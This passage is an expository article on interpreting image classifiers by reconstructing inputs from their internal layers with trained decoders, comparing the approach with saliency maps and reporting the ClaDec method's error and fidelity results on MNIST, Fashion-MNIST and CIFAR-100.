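# Explaining a classifier's decisions by reconstructing its inputs with a decoder

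## What a classifier keeps of its input, and why one would decode it

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label a photograph "dog" or "cat", or identify a handwritten numeral as one of the ten digits. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, which compute their answer in a series of steps called layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using weights learned in training and passes the results to the next layer, until the last one produces a score for every class. The numbers in between determine these scores, but a person can't interpret them by reading them. One way to make sense of them is to train a second network, called a decoder, to turn them back into an image that shows roughly what the classifier has kept of its input.

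Schneider and Vlachos (2022), in *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, trained classifiers on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The classifiers labelled more than 99% of the digits correctly. The errors include a 9, written with a heavy dot, that the network labels as a 7, and the label alone does not show what went wrong.

### From pixels to a label

Write $x$ for the image and $\Phi_\ell(x)$ for the numbers that the classifier computes at layer $\ell$ when it receives $x$. Those numbers are the representation of $x$ at that layer. The final layer produces the logits, one raw score $z_c$ for each class $c$, and a fixed formula, the softmax, converts them into probabilities:

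$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier assigns each input the class with the largest logit. For the misread 9, $z_7$ was larger than $z_9$. The decision boundary between 7 and 9 is the set of representations where these two logits are equal, and the misread digit's representation lies on the wrong side of it.

Training rewards a classifier only for the right label. Teterwak, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* that a network could therefore fit its training data perfectly while discarding everything about an image except its class. For example, a thick upright 9 and a thin slanted one could produce identical logits. Real networks discard much less than this, and a decoder helps us find out how much they keep.

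A decoder $D$ takes a representation and outputs an image, the reconstruction $\hat{x} = D(\Phi_\ell(x))$. It is trained to minimize a reconstruction loss, usually the squared difference between original and reconstruction summed over all pixels, $\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$. Decoders are best known as one half of an autoencoder, in which an encoder compresses an input into a code, a decoder expands the code again, and the two are trained together only to reproduce the input. To explain a classifier, one uses the classifier, with its weights frozen, as the encoder and trains only the decoder.

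A counterfactual is a changed version of an input that the classifier assigns to another class. For the misread 9, it might be the same digit with a firmer loop, which the classifier labels 9. An adversarial example also changes the decision, but through alterations that people barely notice. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a cat so that the network's probability for "boxer" fell from 0.40 to about $10^{-20}$ and its probability for "airliner" rose above 0.9999. The altered photograph meets the definition of a counterfactual, but it teaches people nothing about what separates boxers from airliners. A counterfactual is useful as an explanation only if people can see and name the change.

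### Where a saliency map stops

A more familiar way to explain an image classifier is the saliency map, a picture that scores each part of the input by its influence on the decision. The simplest kind, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes, takes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to every pixel. A pixel shows up bright if a small change to it would move the score a lot. Such maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, the method of Selvaraju and colleagues, gives a coarser and cleaner picture by working on a late convolutional layer. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter $k$ yields a grid of responses $A^k$, its feature map. Grad-CAM computes how the score $y^c$ of class $c$ responds to each entry of each map, then averages over the $Z$ positions $p$ in the grid to get one weight $w_k$ per map:

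$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{p} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k(p)}$$

It adds up the maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero (the function ReLU), which leaves the regions that raise the score of class $c$:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used, the result was a heat map of 14 by 14 cells, which is stretched to cover the image.

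Sometimes a heat map is enough to reveal a fault, because it highlights a region that should not affect the decision. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The network relied on these features because 78% of the doctors in the training pictures were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added male nurses and female doctors, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%.

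Digits are a harder case. *Understanding Generalization, Robustness, and Interpretability in Low-Capacity Neural Networks* (2025) presents gradient maps for small networks that separate 4s from 9s. On a correctly labelled 9, the map highlights the top loop and the long stem, the strokes anyone would point to. If a map for the misread 9 highlighted the same strokes, it would not show whether the network had registered the loop as closed, half open or missing. Schneider and Vlachos ran Grad-CAM on their 9 and learned little from it. On a colour photograph of a girl, Grad-CAM marked the face, but they could not tell whether the network relied on skin colour, on features such as the eyes and nose, or on both.

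Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that, in one of their own examples, the heat map locates the cat but its resolution is too low to show why the network chose "tiger cat" in particular. To fix this, they multiply the heat map by a fine-grained gradient map, which highlights the stripes.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects more strongly to saliency maps, citing a picture of a husky for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look nearly the same. Some methods distinguish classes better than others. In a test by Selvaraju and colleagues, people identified the class in question 61% of the time from sharpened Grad-CAM maps, against 44% from guided backpropagation, an older gradient method. But Rudin also argues that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not tell the user what the network does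 with it, and a sharper map does not solve that problem. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports the same weakness in its own, newer maps, which show which part of the image a decision depends on but not which features are behind it.

### Searching for an image that fits

Reconstruction starts from the representation and works backwards. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, took a photograph $x_0$, recorded its representation $\Phi_0 = \Phi(x_0)$, and then searched for an image that would produce the same numbers. The search begins with random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to lower

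$$\|\Phi(x) - \Phi_0\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{R}(x)$$

The squared distance measures how far the candidate's representation is from the target. The penalty $\mathcal{R}$ is larger for images that do not look like photographs, for instance those with extreme pixel values or abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty.

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the search to every layer of a close copy of AlexNet, a 2012 network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. The first few layers were almost fully invertible. Images reconstructed from the convolutional layers all looked photographic, but they grew fuzzier with depth. In the fully connected layers, every unit draws on the whole image, and the search returned familiar parts in new arrangements. For example, a photograph of a flamingo produced several flamingos at different places and sizes. Repeated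 searches from the logits gave visibly different images with nearly the same logits, and the differences between these images show what the layer has discarded.

In these experiments, the average error at the last layer was only 8.5%, the lowest of any layer, although the images reconstructed from that layer were among the least faithful. The error compares representations, and very different images can produce nearly the same 1,000 scores. Much of the reconstruction's appearance therefore depends on the penalty $\mathcal{R}$. When Mahendran and Vedaldi weakened it considerably, the search still found images whose representations matched closely, but those images barely resembled anything in nature.

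In *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, Shu (2026) complains mainly that many inputs satisfy the match, and the starting point and the penalty decide which of them appears. Researchers still use the search. *Beyond Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), a study of decoding images from brain recordings, runs it directly on pixels, then with an untrained network that generates the candidate image, and then with a diffusion model (an image generator) to keep the result natural.

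### Decoders that learn the way back

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with training. They ran photographs through a frozen AlexNet and, for each layer, trained a separate decoder to predict the photograph from the representation. A finished decoder needs about 5 milliseconds per image, against 6 seconds for the search. Their choice of squared error as the loss also fixes what the output means. Among all possible decoders, the one with the lowest expected error returns

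$$\hat{f}(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}[\,x \mid \phi = \phi_0\,]$$

which is the average of all natural images that share the representation $\phi_0$, weighted by how likely each is. If a layer gives the same representation to 9s of every slant, the best the decoder can do is a smear of all of them. Blur marks what the layer has dropped.

Dosovitskiy and Brox reconstructed images much like the originals from the convolutional layers, with fine detail fading layer by layer. The reconstruction error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one. Colour and rough position could still be recovered from the logits, whereas Mahendran and Vedaldi's deepest images had lost both. An experiment by Dosovitskiy and Brox suggests how the two findings fit together. They made green and blue versions of a photograph of a red apple and decoded the logits of each version. The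 reconstructions had the right colour, and most of the information for them lay in the small scores of classes outside the top five. A search for an image whose scores only have to come close to the target can get those small scores slightly wrong, so it may miss colour information that is there.

For comparison, they also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder, as an autoencoder. It reconstructed images almost perfectly from the last convolutional layer. That layer can hold nearly all the information in an image, so much of what the frozen AlexNet lost there was due to its training as a classifier.

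Averaging blurs the reconstructions. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016), a follow-up by the same two researchers, calls the early results over-smoothed, and later decoders aim for sharper images. Using one of these decoders, Teterwak and colleagues found in 2021 that the logits of larger networks preserve colour, texture and background but lose left-right orientation, exact positions and the number of objects. They suspect that orientation and position are lost because the networks were trained on mirrored and shifted copies of each image with the same label.

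In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) measured how much of each layer's input a simple decoder can recover from that layer's output. They tested each layer separately because a reconstruction of the whole image mixes the effects of all the layers with the decoder's assumptions about what images look like. In seven of nine networks, the recoverable share of the variance fell from about 1.0 at the first layer to between 0.1 and 0.4 at the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one pixel. In an eighth, EfficientNet-B0, the share was still 0.79 at the last such layer. How tightly a layer compresses its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did.

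What an encoder keeps of its input also depends on its training task. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) reconstructed images from the features of SigLIP and SigLIP2, two image encoders of the same design. SigLIP was trained only to match images with texts, while SigLIP2 was also trained on tasks such as captioning and predicting hidden content. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes they tried, though the two encoders were also trained on slightly different data.

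### What a layer holds, what the classifier uses, what would change its decision

Schneider and Vlachos decoded successive layers of a network that had misread a 9 as a 7. In the image from the third-to-last layer, the 9's loop was not quite closed. The gap was wider in the next image, and the last layer's image was a 7. What information a layer holds, what the classifier uses, and what would change its decision are separate questions, so these images alone don't show that the network answered 7 because the loop opened.

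Decoding can show what a layer holds, which is often more than the task requires. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, whether an image contained, say, a blue sphere. They could predict little from the logits for "yes" and "no" beyond what affected the answer. With more of the top logits, they could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question had not mentioned.

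A representation can contain information that does not affect the classifier's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes "leftover" information that later computation never accesses, and the philosopher David Chalmers also distinguishes between containing information and using it in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Testing whether a network uses information requires intervening on its representation. Huang and Chang (2025) did this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* with a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and carries a list of numbers, or token, for each patch, plus a summary token for the final answer. Their network counted black shapes on a grid. They copied single tokens from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the count changed.

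In the final layers, a probe (a simple classifier trained on the representation) could read the total count from an object's token with over 90% accuracy, yet swapping that token did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate, but swapping the token changed the answer from one to two. This result comes from one small model on artificial images, so it does not show how common such mismatches are. It does show that a faithful reconstruction is not proof that the model uses the reconstructed information. Another kind of intervention erases the information to test its effect. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that Elazar and colleagues did this in 2021, calling it "amnesic probing", and found that how well a probe can read a property does not necessarily reflect how much the task depends on it.

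A counterfactual is a changed version of the input that would change the classifier's decision, and there is usually more than one. For the misclassified 9, closing the loop might restore the right label, but so might adding a little adversarial noise and leaving the loop open. Knowing which information the network used narrows the candidates but doesn't pick one. A decoder can propose a candidate if it also receives class information. Switching the class to 9 produces a label-changed reconstruction, which is the same digit redrawn under the other label. This reconstruction counts as a counterfactual only if the classifier labels it 9.

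## Training a decoder on a frozen classifier

A blurred patch in a reconstruction can mean that the classifier dropped a detail or that the decoder failed to reproduce it. In *Explaining Neural Networks by Decoding Layer Activations*, Schneider and Vlachos (2020) proposed ClaDec (short for "classifier-decoder"), a training procedure that helps to tell these cases apart. Their 2022 paper, the one with the misread 9, is the longer journal version, with a deeper network and more tests.

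### The procedure

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ of a trained classifier. Everything up to that layer now serves as the encoder.
2. Freeze the classifier's weights, run a set of images through it, and record the representation $\Phi_\ell(x)$ of each.
3. Train a decoder to turn each representation back into its image, lowering the squared pixel error.
4. Build a reference autoencoder whose encoder and decoder have the same design as the first pair. Train both halves together, from scratch, to copy the same images.
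5. For the image in question, compare three pictures: the input $x$, the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ from the frozen classifier, and the reference autoencoder's copy $\hat{x}_R$.

Once both networks are trained, an explanation takes one pass through each of them.

In the journal version, Schneider and Vlachos explained two classifiers, VGG-11, which is a plain stack of convolutional layers, and ResNet-10, which has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST, which has 70,000 grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags in ten classes, and CIFAR-100, which has 60,000 colour pictures of objects in 100 classes. All images were 32 by 32 pixels. The full decoder for VGG has one fully connected layer followed by five "deconvolutional" layers, each of which doubles the width and height of its grid. Decoders for earlier layers, whose grids are already larger,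 have fewer deconvolutional layers. Schneider and Vlachos trained every decoder and reference autoencoder for 64 epochs, or passes through the data, and repeated each experiment five times.

### Separating the classifier's losses from the decoder's

The reference autoencoder works under the same limits as the classifier and its decoder: the same layer sizes, the same decoder design, the same images. Its training serves copying and nothing else. The total change from input to reconstruction therefore splits into two parts:

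$$x - \hat{x} = (x - \hat{x}_R) + (\hat{x}_R - \hat{x})$$

Even an encoder trained only to preserve the image loses $x - \hat{x}_R$, so this part of the error is not evidence about the classifier. Only $\hat{x}_R - \hat{x}$ can be due to the classifier.

Schneider and Vlachos illustrate this with handbags from Fashion-MNIST, decoded from the ten numbers of the last layer. Both the reconstruction and the reference copy lack the bags' fine texture, so one can't conclude that the classifier ignores texture. The grey tones, however, are missing only from the reconstruction. Schneider and Vlachos attribute that loss to the classifier, which apparently does not need the exact shade of a bag to recognise it. Where the reference copy is indistinguishable from the input, as it is for most MNIST digits, one can compare the reconstruction with the input directly. If the reconstruction and the reference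 copy look alike throughout, either the method has little to offer for that layer or the classifier has learned much the same features as an autoencoder would.

Dosovitskiy and Brox trained autoencoders for comparison with the frozen AlexNet, and the results show why even a shallow layer needs a baseline. Reconstructions from AlexNet's first layer had a fairly high error, and those from the fourth layer were the best. The first layer moves its filters across the image four pixels at a time and then keeps only the largest response in each neighbourhood, which destroys detail whatever the weights are. When Dosovitskiy and Brox removed the four-pixel step, the error fell considerably.

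The rule can fail because a detail that appears in the reference copy but not in the reconstruction may still be in the representation, in a form that this particular decoder can't extract. The reference decoder has an advantage because its encoder adapted to it during training. In their 2026 study of single layers, Spiridonov and colleagues tested how much decoder size matters. They hoped that making an already enlarged decoder four times wider would change the recoverable share of the variance by less than 0.01 in at least 80% of 60 test cases. The change was that small in only 63% of cases, and the failures were concentrated in layers that compress their input. Wider decoders kept recovering more from those layers, so a reconstruction gives a lower bound on what they hold. The choice of decoder mattered less for comparisons between encoders. Switching from the simplest decoder to the widest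 left the ranking of a trained and a random encoder unchanged in 18 of 20 cases.

The random encoder, which has the classifier's design but untrained weights, is a useful second reference because it shows how much of the loss the design alone would cause. In 10 of the 13 networks that Spiridonov and colleagues compared, the decoder recovered slightly less from trained layers than from random ones, averaged over all layers. The largest average drop was 0.103, in AlexNet, and the largest gain was 0.039, in a ResNet trained on ten classes of small pictures. Schneider and Vlachos also got a lower reconstruction error from an untrained classifier than from a trained one.

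Allakhverdov and colleagues (2025) did not use a reference autoencoder. They argue that the decoder's distortions are small and equally affect all the encoders they compare. This defence is reasonable for ranking encoders, but weaker for explaining why a particular detail is missing from a particular picture.

### Weighing pixel error against classification error

With squared error alone, the classifier influences the decoder only through the representations it supplies. Schneider and Vlachos suspected that such reconstructions reflect the images more than they reflect the classifier. They therefore added a term to the decoder's loss:

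$$L = (1-\alpha)\sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{class}}\big(C(\hat{x}),\,y\big)$$

Here $C$ is the frozen classifier, which takes the reconstruction as input, and $y$ is the true label. The classification loss $\ell_{\text{class}}$ is small when $C$ gives the reconstruction a high probability of being in class $y$. The weight $\alpha$ ranges from 0, where the decoder learns only to match pixels, to 1, where it learns only to produce pictures that $C$ labels correctly.

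To measure the effect, they trained a fresh classifier on the reconstructions and recorded its accuracy on held-out data. These are the results for Fashion-MNIST, decoded from the last convolutional layer:

| $\alpha$ | VGG: pixel error | VGG: accuracy of new classifier | ResNet: pixel error | ResNet: accuracy of new classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.49 | 0.882 | 12.2 | 0.898 |
| 0.9 | 8.35 | 0.901 | 13.3 | 0.909 |
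| 0.99 | – | – | 19.0 | 0.911 |
| 0.999 | 25.4 | 0.903 | 34.5 | 0.911 |
| 1 | 285.5 | 0.903 | 416.5 | 0.912 |

For VGG, raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.9 adds 1.9 percentage points of accuracy and increases the pixel error by about 11%. Raising it further to 1 adds only 0.2 points and multiplies the error by 34. A weight of 0.9 favors the classification term less than it seems to, because the pixel term is a sum over all the pixels of an image and the classification term is a single number. Anyone using another image size or loss would have to tune $\alpha$ again.

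At low values of $\alpha$, the handbags in the pictures keep their various handles. As $\alpha$ rises, the handles gradually become uniform, which Schneider and Vlachos interpret as a pull towards a prototype, a typical bag that the classifier recognises easily. At $\alpha = 1$, people can no longer recognise the pictures, yet the new classifier learns from them as well as from any others, so its accuracy can be high even when the pictures explain nothing to a human reader.

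*Variational Feature Compression for Model-Specific Representations* (2026) uses the same effect for a different purpose. It describes a decoder that turns a compressed code of 512 numbers into a picture for one designated classifier. The training loss is that classifier's error alone, with no pixel term, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. The purpose is to keep the picture useful to the designated classifier while removing the incentive to retain details that other models could exploit. A picture that suits one classifier and little else would fail as an explanation.

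Training needs labels only when $\alpha > 0$, because the added term uses the true label $y$ rather than the classifier's decision. If the classifier misclassifies a 9 as a 7, the term rewards a picture that the classifier would classify as a 9, which works against showing the mistake. This will seldom matter during training if the classifier is right on almost all its training images. For a classifier with many errors, it would make more sense to replace $y$ with the classifier's own decision.

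### A worked example with two features

Schneider and Vlachos use a linear model to explain why a classifier's representation gives worse reconstructions but still keeps what matters. The model compresses its input into one number, and the explanation is easy to check with concrete values.

Suppose that each picture of a garment has just two features, overall brightness $x_1$ and sleeve length $x_2$. Both average zero and they are uncorrelated. Brightness varies more: its variance is 4, that of sleeve length is 1. An encoder computes a single number $y = e_1x_1 + e_2x_2$, and a linear decoder multiplies $y$ by one constant per feature to estimate both. The constants with the lowest squared error are

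$$r_1 = \frac{4e_1}{4e_1^2 + e_2^2}, \qquad r_2 = \frac{e_2}{4e_1^2 + e_2^2}$$

An autoencoder learns what to store, and storing the feature with the larger variance gives the lowest error, so $y = x_1$. The decoder then reproduces brightness exactly and sets sleeve length to its average, zero. The expected squared error is the variance of sleeve length, which is 1.

Now suppose a classifier tells pullovers from T-shirts by sleeve length alone, so $y = x_2$. A decoder trained on this score reproduces sleeve length exactly. Brightness is uncorrelated with sleeve length, so the decoder's best estimate of it is zero. The expected total error is 4, four times the autoencoder's, but the reconstruction contains everything the classifier uses and nothing else. The autoencoder's reconstruction is useless for telling the garments apart.

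A classifier that adds the two features, $y = x_1 + x_2$, falls in between. The constants become 0.8 and 0.2, and each feature is left with an error of 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The decoder recovers 80% of the variance of brightness and 20% of the variance of sleeve length, which are also the shares that the two features contribute to the variance of the score. This match depends on the features being uncorrelated and the representation being a single score, whereas real layers hold many numbers and real features are rarely independent.

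Schneider and Vlachos add that a nonlinear encoder could, in theory, store an entire image in one real number of unlimited precision. The losses in practice come from what networks manage to learn, not from a hard limit on what one number can hold.

The example also shows that squared error is a poor measure of information, since it gives the most weight to whatever varies most. Spiridonov and colleagues found the same discrepancy with statistics from a real ResNet. They modelled the inputs of four layers as Gaussian noise with the measured covariances, which let them compute the information exactly. In three of the layers, the trained filters passed on less information than random filters at every noise level tested. Yet in two of those three, when the noise was low, a linear decoder recovered more of the input's variance from the trained filters than from the random ones.

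### Reconstruction error, layer by layer

The measured errors on real images follow the same pattern. Each cell gives the error of the decoder trained on the frozen classifier, followed by the error of the reference autoencoder. For ResNet, every "layer" except the last is the output of a whole block.

| Layer, counted from the output | VGG, MNIST | VGG, Fashion-MNIST | VGG, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, MNIST | ResNet, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
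|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 0.374 / 0.028 | 0.240 / 0.038 | 0.16 / 0.12 | 0.172 / 0.019 | 0.144 / 0.029 | 0.185 / 0.071 |
| 2nd | 0.139 / 0.012 | 0.109 / 0.017 | 0.11 / 0.06 | 0.0148 / 0.0004 | 0.0222 / 0.0006 | 0.057 / 0.002 |
| 3rd | 0.074 / 0.010 | 0.062 / 0.013 | 0.13 / 0.05 | 0.0045 / 0.0002 | 0.0069 / 0.0004 | 0.014 / 0.001 |
| 4th | 0.038 / 0.003 | 0.042 / 0.003 | 0.10 / 0.02 | 0.0026 / 0.0001 | 0.0171 / 0.0006 | 0.015 / 0.002 |
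| 5th | 0.029 / 0.002 | 0.038 / 0.002 | 0.08 / 0.01 | 0.0010 / 0.0006 | 0.0023 / 0.0015 | 0.003 / 0.005 |

The classifier's error exceeds the reference's in 29 of the 30 cells, and with few exceptions both errors grow towards the output. They rise steeply at the last layer because it has only one number per class. On MNIST, the error from VGG's last layer is 13 times the reference's. On CIFAR-100 it is only a third higher, mainly because the reference also does badly, as a hundred numbers are too few to reconstruct such varied pictures well. A small gap can therefore mean either that the classifier kept nearly all the information about the input or that the reference lost nearly as much as the classifier did.

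Reconstruction errors are far lower for ResNet than for VGG in the layers before the last. Schneider and Vlachos attribute this to ResNet's shortcut connections, which help information pass through the network, and to its grid, which is still 4 by 4 just before the final layer, whereas VGG's shrinks much sooner.

The one exception is the fifth layer from the end of ResNet on CIFAR-100, where the decoder on the frozen classifier has an error of 0.003, compared with 0.005 for the reference autoencoder. In principle, the reference could always do at least as well by learning the classifier's weights, so its training evidently stopped short of the best solution. When both errors are this small, the difference between them depends more on training than on the classifier.

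### A measure of fidelity

Low pixel error makes a reconstruction look familiar, but it doesn't make it faithful. For faithfulness, which they call fidelity, Schneider and Vlachos use a test based on a new classifier. If the reconstructions capture what a good classifier relies on, they reason, another classifier should learn the task well from them. They train one new classifier on the reconstructions and another, of the same design, on the reference copies, and subtract:

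$$\Delta\text{Acc} = \text{Acc}(\text{trained on } \hat{x}) - \text{Acc}(\text{trained on } \hat{x}_R)$$

A positive value is surprising at first because it means the new classifier learns less from the reference copies, even though they are closer to the originals. The differences are in percentage points. Schneider and Vlachos seem to have subtracted before rounding, so they can deviate slightly from the differences between the rounded accuracies.

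| Layer, counted from the output | VGG, MNIST | VGG, Fashion-MNIST | VGG, CIFAR-100 | ResNet, MNIST | ResNet, Fashion-MNIST | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | +0.4 | −1.1 | −5 | +1.19 | −0.6 | −12 |
| 2nd | +0.5 | −0.3 | +5 | +0.09 | +0.89 | +7 |
| 3rd | +0.3 | +0.2 | +6 | +0.06 | +0.43 | +1.8 |
| 4th | +0.3 | +0.8 | +7 | +0.01 | +0.52 | +1.5 |
| 5th | +0.1 | +1.2 | +6 | −0.02 | +0.12 | −0.1 |

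The measure is positive almost everywhere between the second and fourth layers from the end. The gains are largest on CIFAR-100, the hardest of the three tasks, and tiny on MNIST, where every new classifier scores above 98%, leaving little room for improvement. At the last layer, the measure is negative for both networks on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100. With ResNet on CIFAR-100, a new classifier reaches 38.9% on the reconstructions and 50.8% on the reference copies.

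Schneider and Vlachos attribute the reversal to the last layer, which has few numbers, often with only a handful active, and whose reconstructions are blurry or show a generic member of the class. The way the test is scored may also contribute. It compares the new classifier's answers with the true labels, so if the frozen classifier mistakes a 9 for a 7 and the reconstruction faithfully shows a 7, it counts as a bad 9. The more clearly a layer expresses the classifier's mistakes, the worse its result. This would fit the positive values on MNIST, where mistakes are rare, but it can't account for all of the drop on CIFAR-100. The frozen VGG labels more than 45% of those pictures correctly, while a new classifier trained on its last-layer reconstructions manages only 31%, so the decoder has lost some of the information in the last layer's scores.

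The sign of $\Delta\text{Acc}$ at the last layer is not stable either. In the 2020 version, Schneider and Vlachos used a smaller network, VGG-5, and found a clear gain on Fashion-MNIST, with 89% accuracy on the reconstructions against 83% on the reference copies. With VGG-11 the figures were 90.5% and 91.7%. The gain of six points became a loss of one mostly because accuracy on the reference copies rose by almost nine points, while accuracy on the reconstructions hardly changed. Schneider and Vlachos also changed how they trained the classifiers, so one can't say whether the deeper network or the new training made the difference. Either way, $\Delta\text{Acc}$ depends heavily on the quality of the reference autoencoder, and a weak one makes the explanation look better than it is.

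Another objection is that the advantage may come from the labels used to train the frozen classifier. Schneider and Vlachos require that explanations bring in no outside knowledge that helps with the task, and they hold that theirs meet this condition. But the frozen classifier was trained with labels, while the reference autoencoder was not. The frozen classifier has therefore already done some of the work of separating the classes, and this alone would raise the accuracy of a new classifier trained on the reconstructions, whether or not a person could see in the pictures what the frozen classifier relies on.

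Some researchers test a saliency map by removing the features it marks and retraining a model on the altered inputs. *Don't be fooled* (2023) points out that this test can give a high score to a method that merely encodes the label in the *positions* of the removed features, because the retrained model can read the label from the pattern of gaps without learning anything from the features themselves. The unrecognisable pictures at $\alpha = 1$ raise the same suspicion about reconstructions. They reach the highest accuracy in the test, but people can't name what the new classifier picks up from them.

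So a positive $\Delta\text{Acc}$ is good evidence that the reconstructions, as a set, carry class information in a form a network can easily learn from. It doesn't show that the frozen classifier uses the visible features, or that any single reconstruction is reliable.

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) introduces a test that is harder to game. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model and is given the teacher's explanations during training, but not at test time. Explanations are scored by how much they improve the student's imitation. Hiding a label in an explanation doesn't help, because the student is tested without it. The paper applies the test to methods that highlight words in text classification and question answering. For a decoder, the equivalent would be to train a student on images together with their reconstructions, then measure how often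 it agrees with the frozen classifier on new images without reconstructions. This would also remove the penalty for showing the classifier's mistakes, since the student's target is the classifier's decision and not the true label.

### Choosing the layer, the data and the budget

The best layer to decode depends on the question. Decoding an early layer gives a near copy of the input, which confirms that little has been lost by then but doesn't help explain the decision. The last layer is closest to the decision but yields generic pictures. Schneider and Vlachos got their most informative results by decoding several layers in turn and looking for where a change first appears. In the 2020 version, for instance, a misclassified sandal reconstructed from the third-to-last layer had already lost the gaps between its straps and looked like a sneaker, while a correctly classified sandal still had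 its gaps at that layer.

A single decoder trained on many layers at once would probably reveal little about the deep layers, where the decision takes shape. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* (2026) examines decoders that read 23 layers of an image encoder together, and measures each layer's average contribution to pixel accuracy over random orders of adding the layers. The five shallowest layers contributed most, which suggests that such a decoder produces good pictures largely from layers that have not yet discarded much information.

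A decoder can also be trained on only some of a layer's neurons. Schneider and Vlachos used about 2% of the neurons in VGG's last convolutional layer. The decoders reconstructed some classes as recognisable prototypes and others as faint overlays, such as a sneaker over a pair of trousers. Overlays appear when none of the chosen neurons responds specifically to the class, so the decoder averages over the candidates. Neurons in a layer are often correlated, so even when a small group gives a good reconstruction, other neurons may hold the same information.

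Reconstructions also depend on how long the classifier was trained. Schneider and Prabhushankar (2023), in *Understanding and Leveraging the Learning Phases of Neural Networks*, trained new decoders at many points during a classifier's training. The reconstruction error stayed almost constant at first, then fell, then rose while accuracy kept improving. This pattern was strongest near the output and did not appear in early layers. They proved that the fall and rise occur in single-layer networks, using a simplified model of the data in which some members of a class show its features strongly and others weakly. Early in training, the classifier becomes confident only about the strong examples, so its output indicates how strongly an example shows the features. Later it becomes confident about the weak examples too, so the outputs converge and the decoder can no longer distinguish strong examples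 from weak ones. Two equally accurate classifiers may therefore give different reconstructions because one was trained for longer.

The decoder needs enough images similar to those the classifier learned from. MNIST and CIFAR-100 are about the same size, but CIFAR-100 divides its images among ten times as many classes, and its reconstructions are much harder to interpret. If the reference copy is poor, the decoder may not have enough suitable data. Schneider and Vlachos suggest enlarging a small set with altered copies of its images, or starting from an autoencoder already trained on other data.

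Decoders for larger images can be trained without an enormous collection. Dosovitskiy and Brox used the full ImageNet training set, on which AlexNet had also been trained, and ran 15 to 60 epochs depending on the depth of the decoder. Allakhverdov and colleagues used 115,000 everyday photographs and 40 epochs for modern encoders such as SigLIP2. Their decoder has four transformer blocks, which let each position in the grid use information from all the others, followed by layers that enlarge the grid to the full image. Before decoding, they scale the vector at each position to length one. This reduces the effect of outliers but discards the original lengths, so the decoder can't show any information the encoder stores in them.

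They also warn that the decoder's output may be inconsistent or implausible if someone alters a representation so that it lies far from all those the training images produce. The decoder learns to invert the encoder only where it has examples, so these failures are the decoder's fault. This applies to any attempt to change a label and decode again.

Almost all the computation goes into preparation, which Schneider and Vlachos estimate takes roughly as much as training the classifier. Each further layer needs its own decoder and reference autoencoder, and the fidelity measure adds two new classifiers per layer. Grad-CAM needs no preparation. LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, has to fit a new model for every explanation and can end up needing far more computation. Training a decoder is therefore worthwhile when there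 are many decisions to examine in the same classifier. A decoder trained with squared error will still blur any details the representation doesn't determine, and adversarial and diffusion decoders avoid the blur only by adding details of their own.

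## Choosing how the decoder fills in missing detail

If two 9s share a representation but only one has a heavy dot, the decoder must output a single picture for both. Whether and how the dot appears in that picture depends on the decoder's training, especially its loss.

### What squared error does with two possible pixels

Take a pixel that is black (0) in half of the images sharing a representation and white (1) in the other half. If the decoder outputs the grey level $c$, its expected squared error is

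$$\tfrac12 c^2 + \tfrac12 (1-c)^2 = \left(c-\tfrac12\right)^2 + \tfrac14$$

The expected error is smallest, at 0.25, when the decoder outputs $c = 0.5$, a mid-grey that none of the images contains. Outputting either black or white gives an expected error of 0.5. If the pixel is white in a share $p$ of the images, the best output is $p$, so on black-and-white images one can read the grey level as the probability that the pixel is white.

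The same thing happens to whole objects. *Pixel Recursive Super Resolution* (2017) describes a dataset in which each digit appears at random in the top-left or bottom-right corner. A model trained with squared error predicted a blend of both positions, which never occurs in the data. A model that generates pixels one at a time, each depending on those before it, put the digit in one corner or the other.

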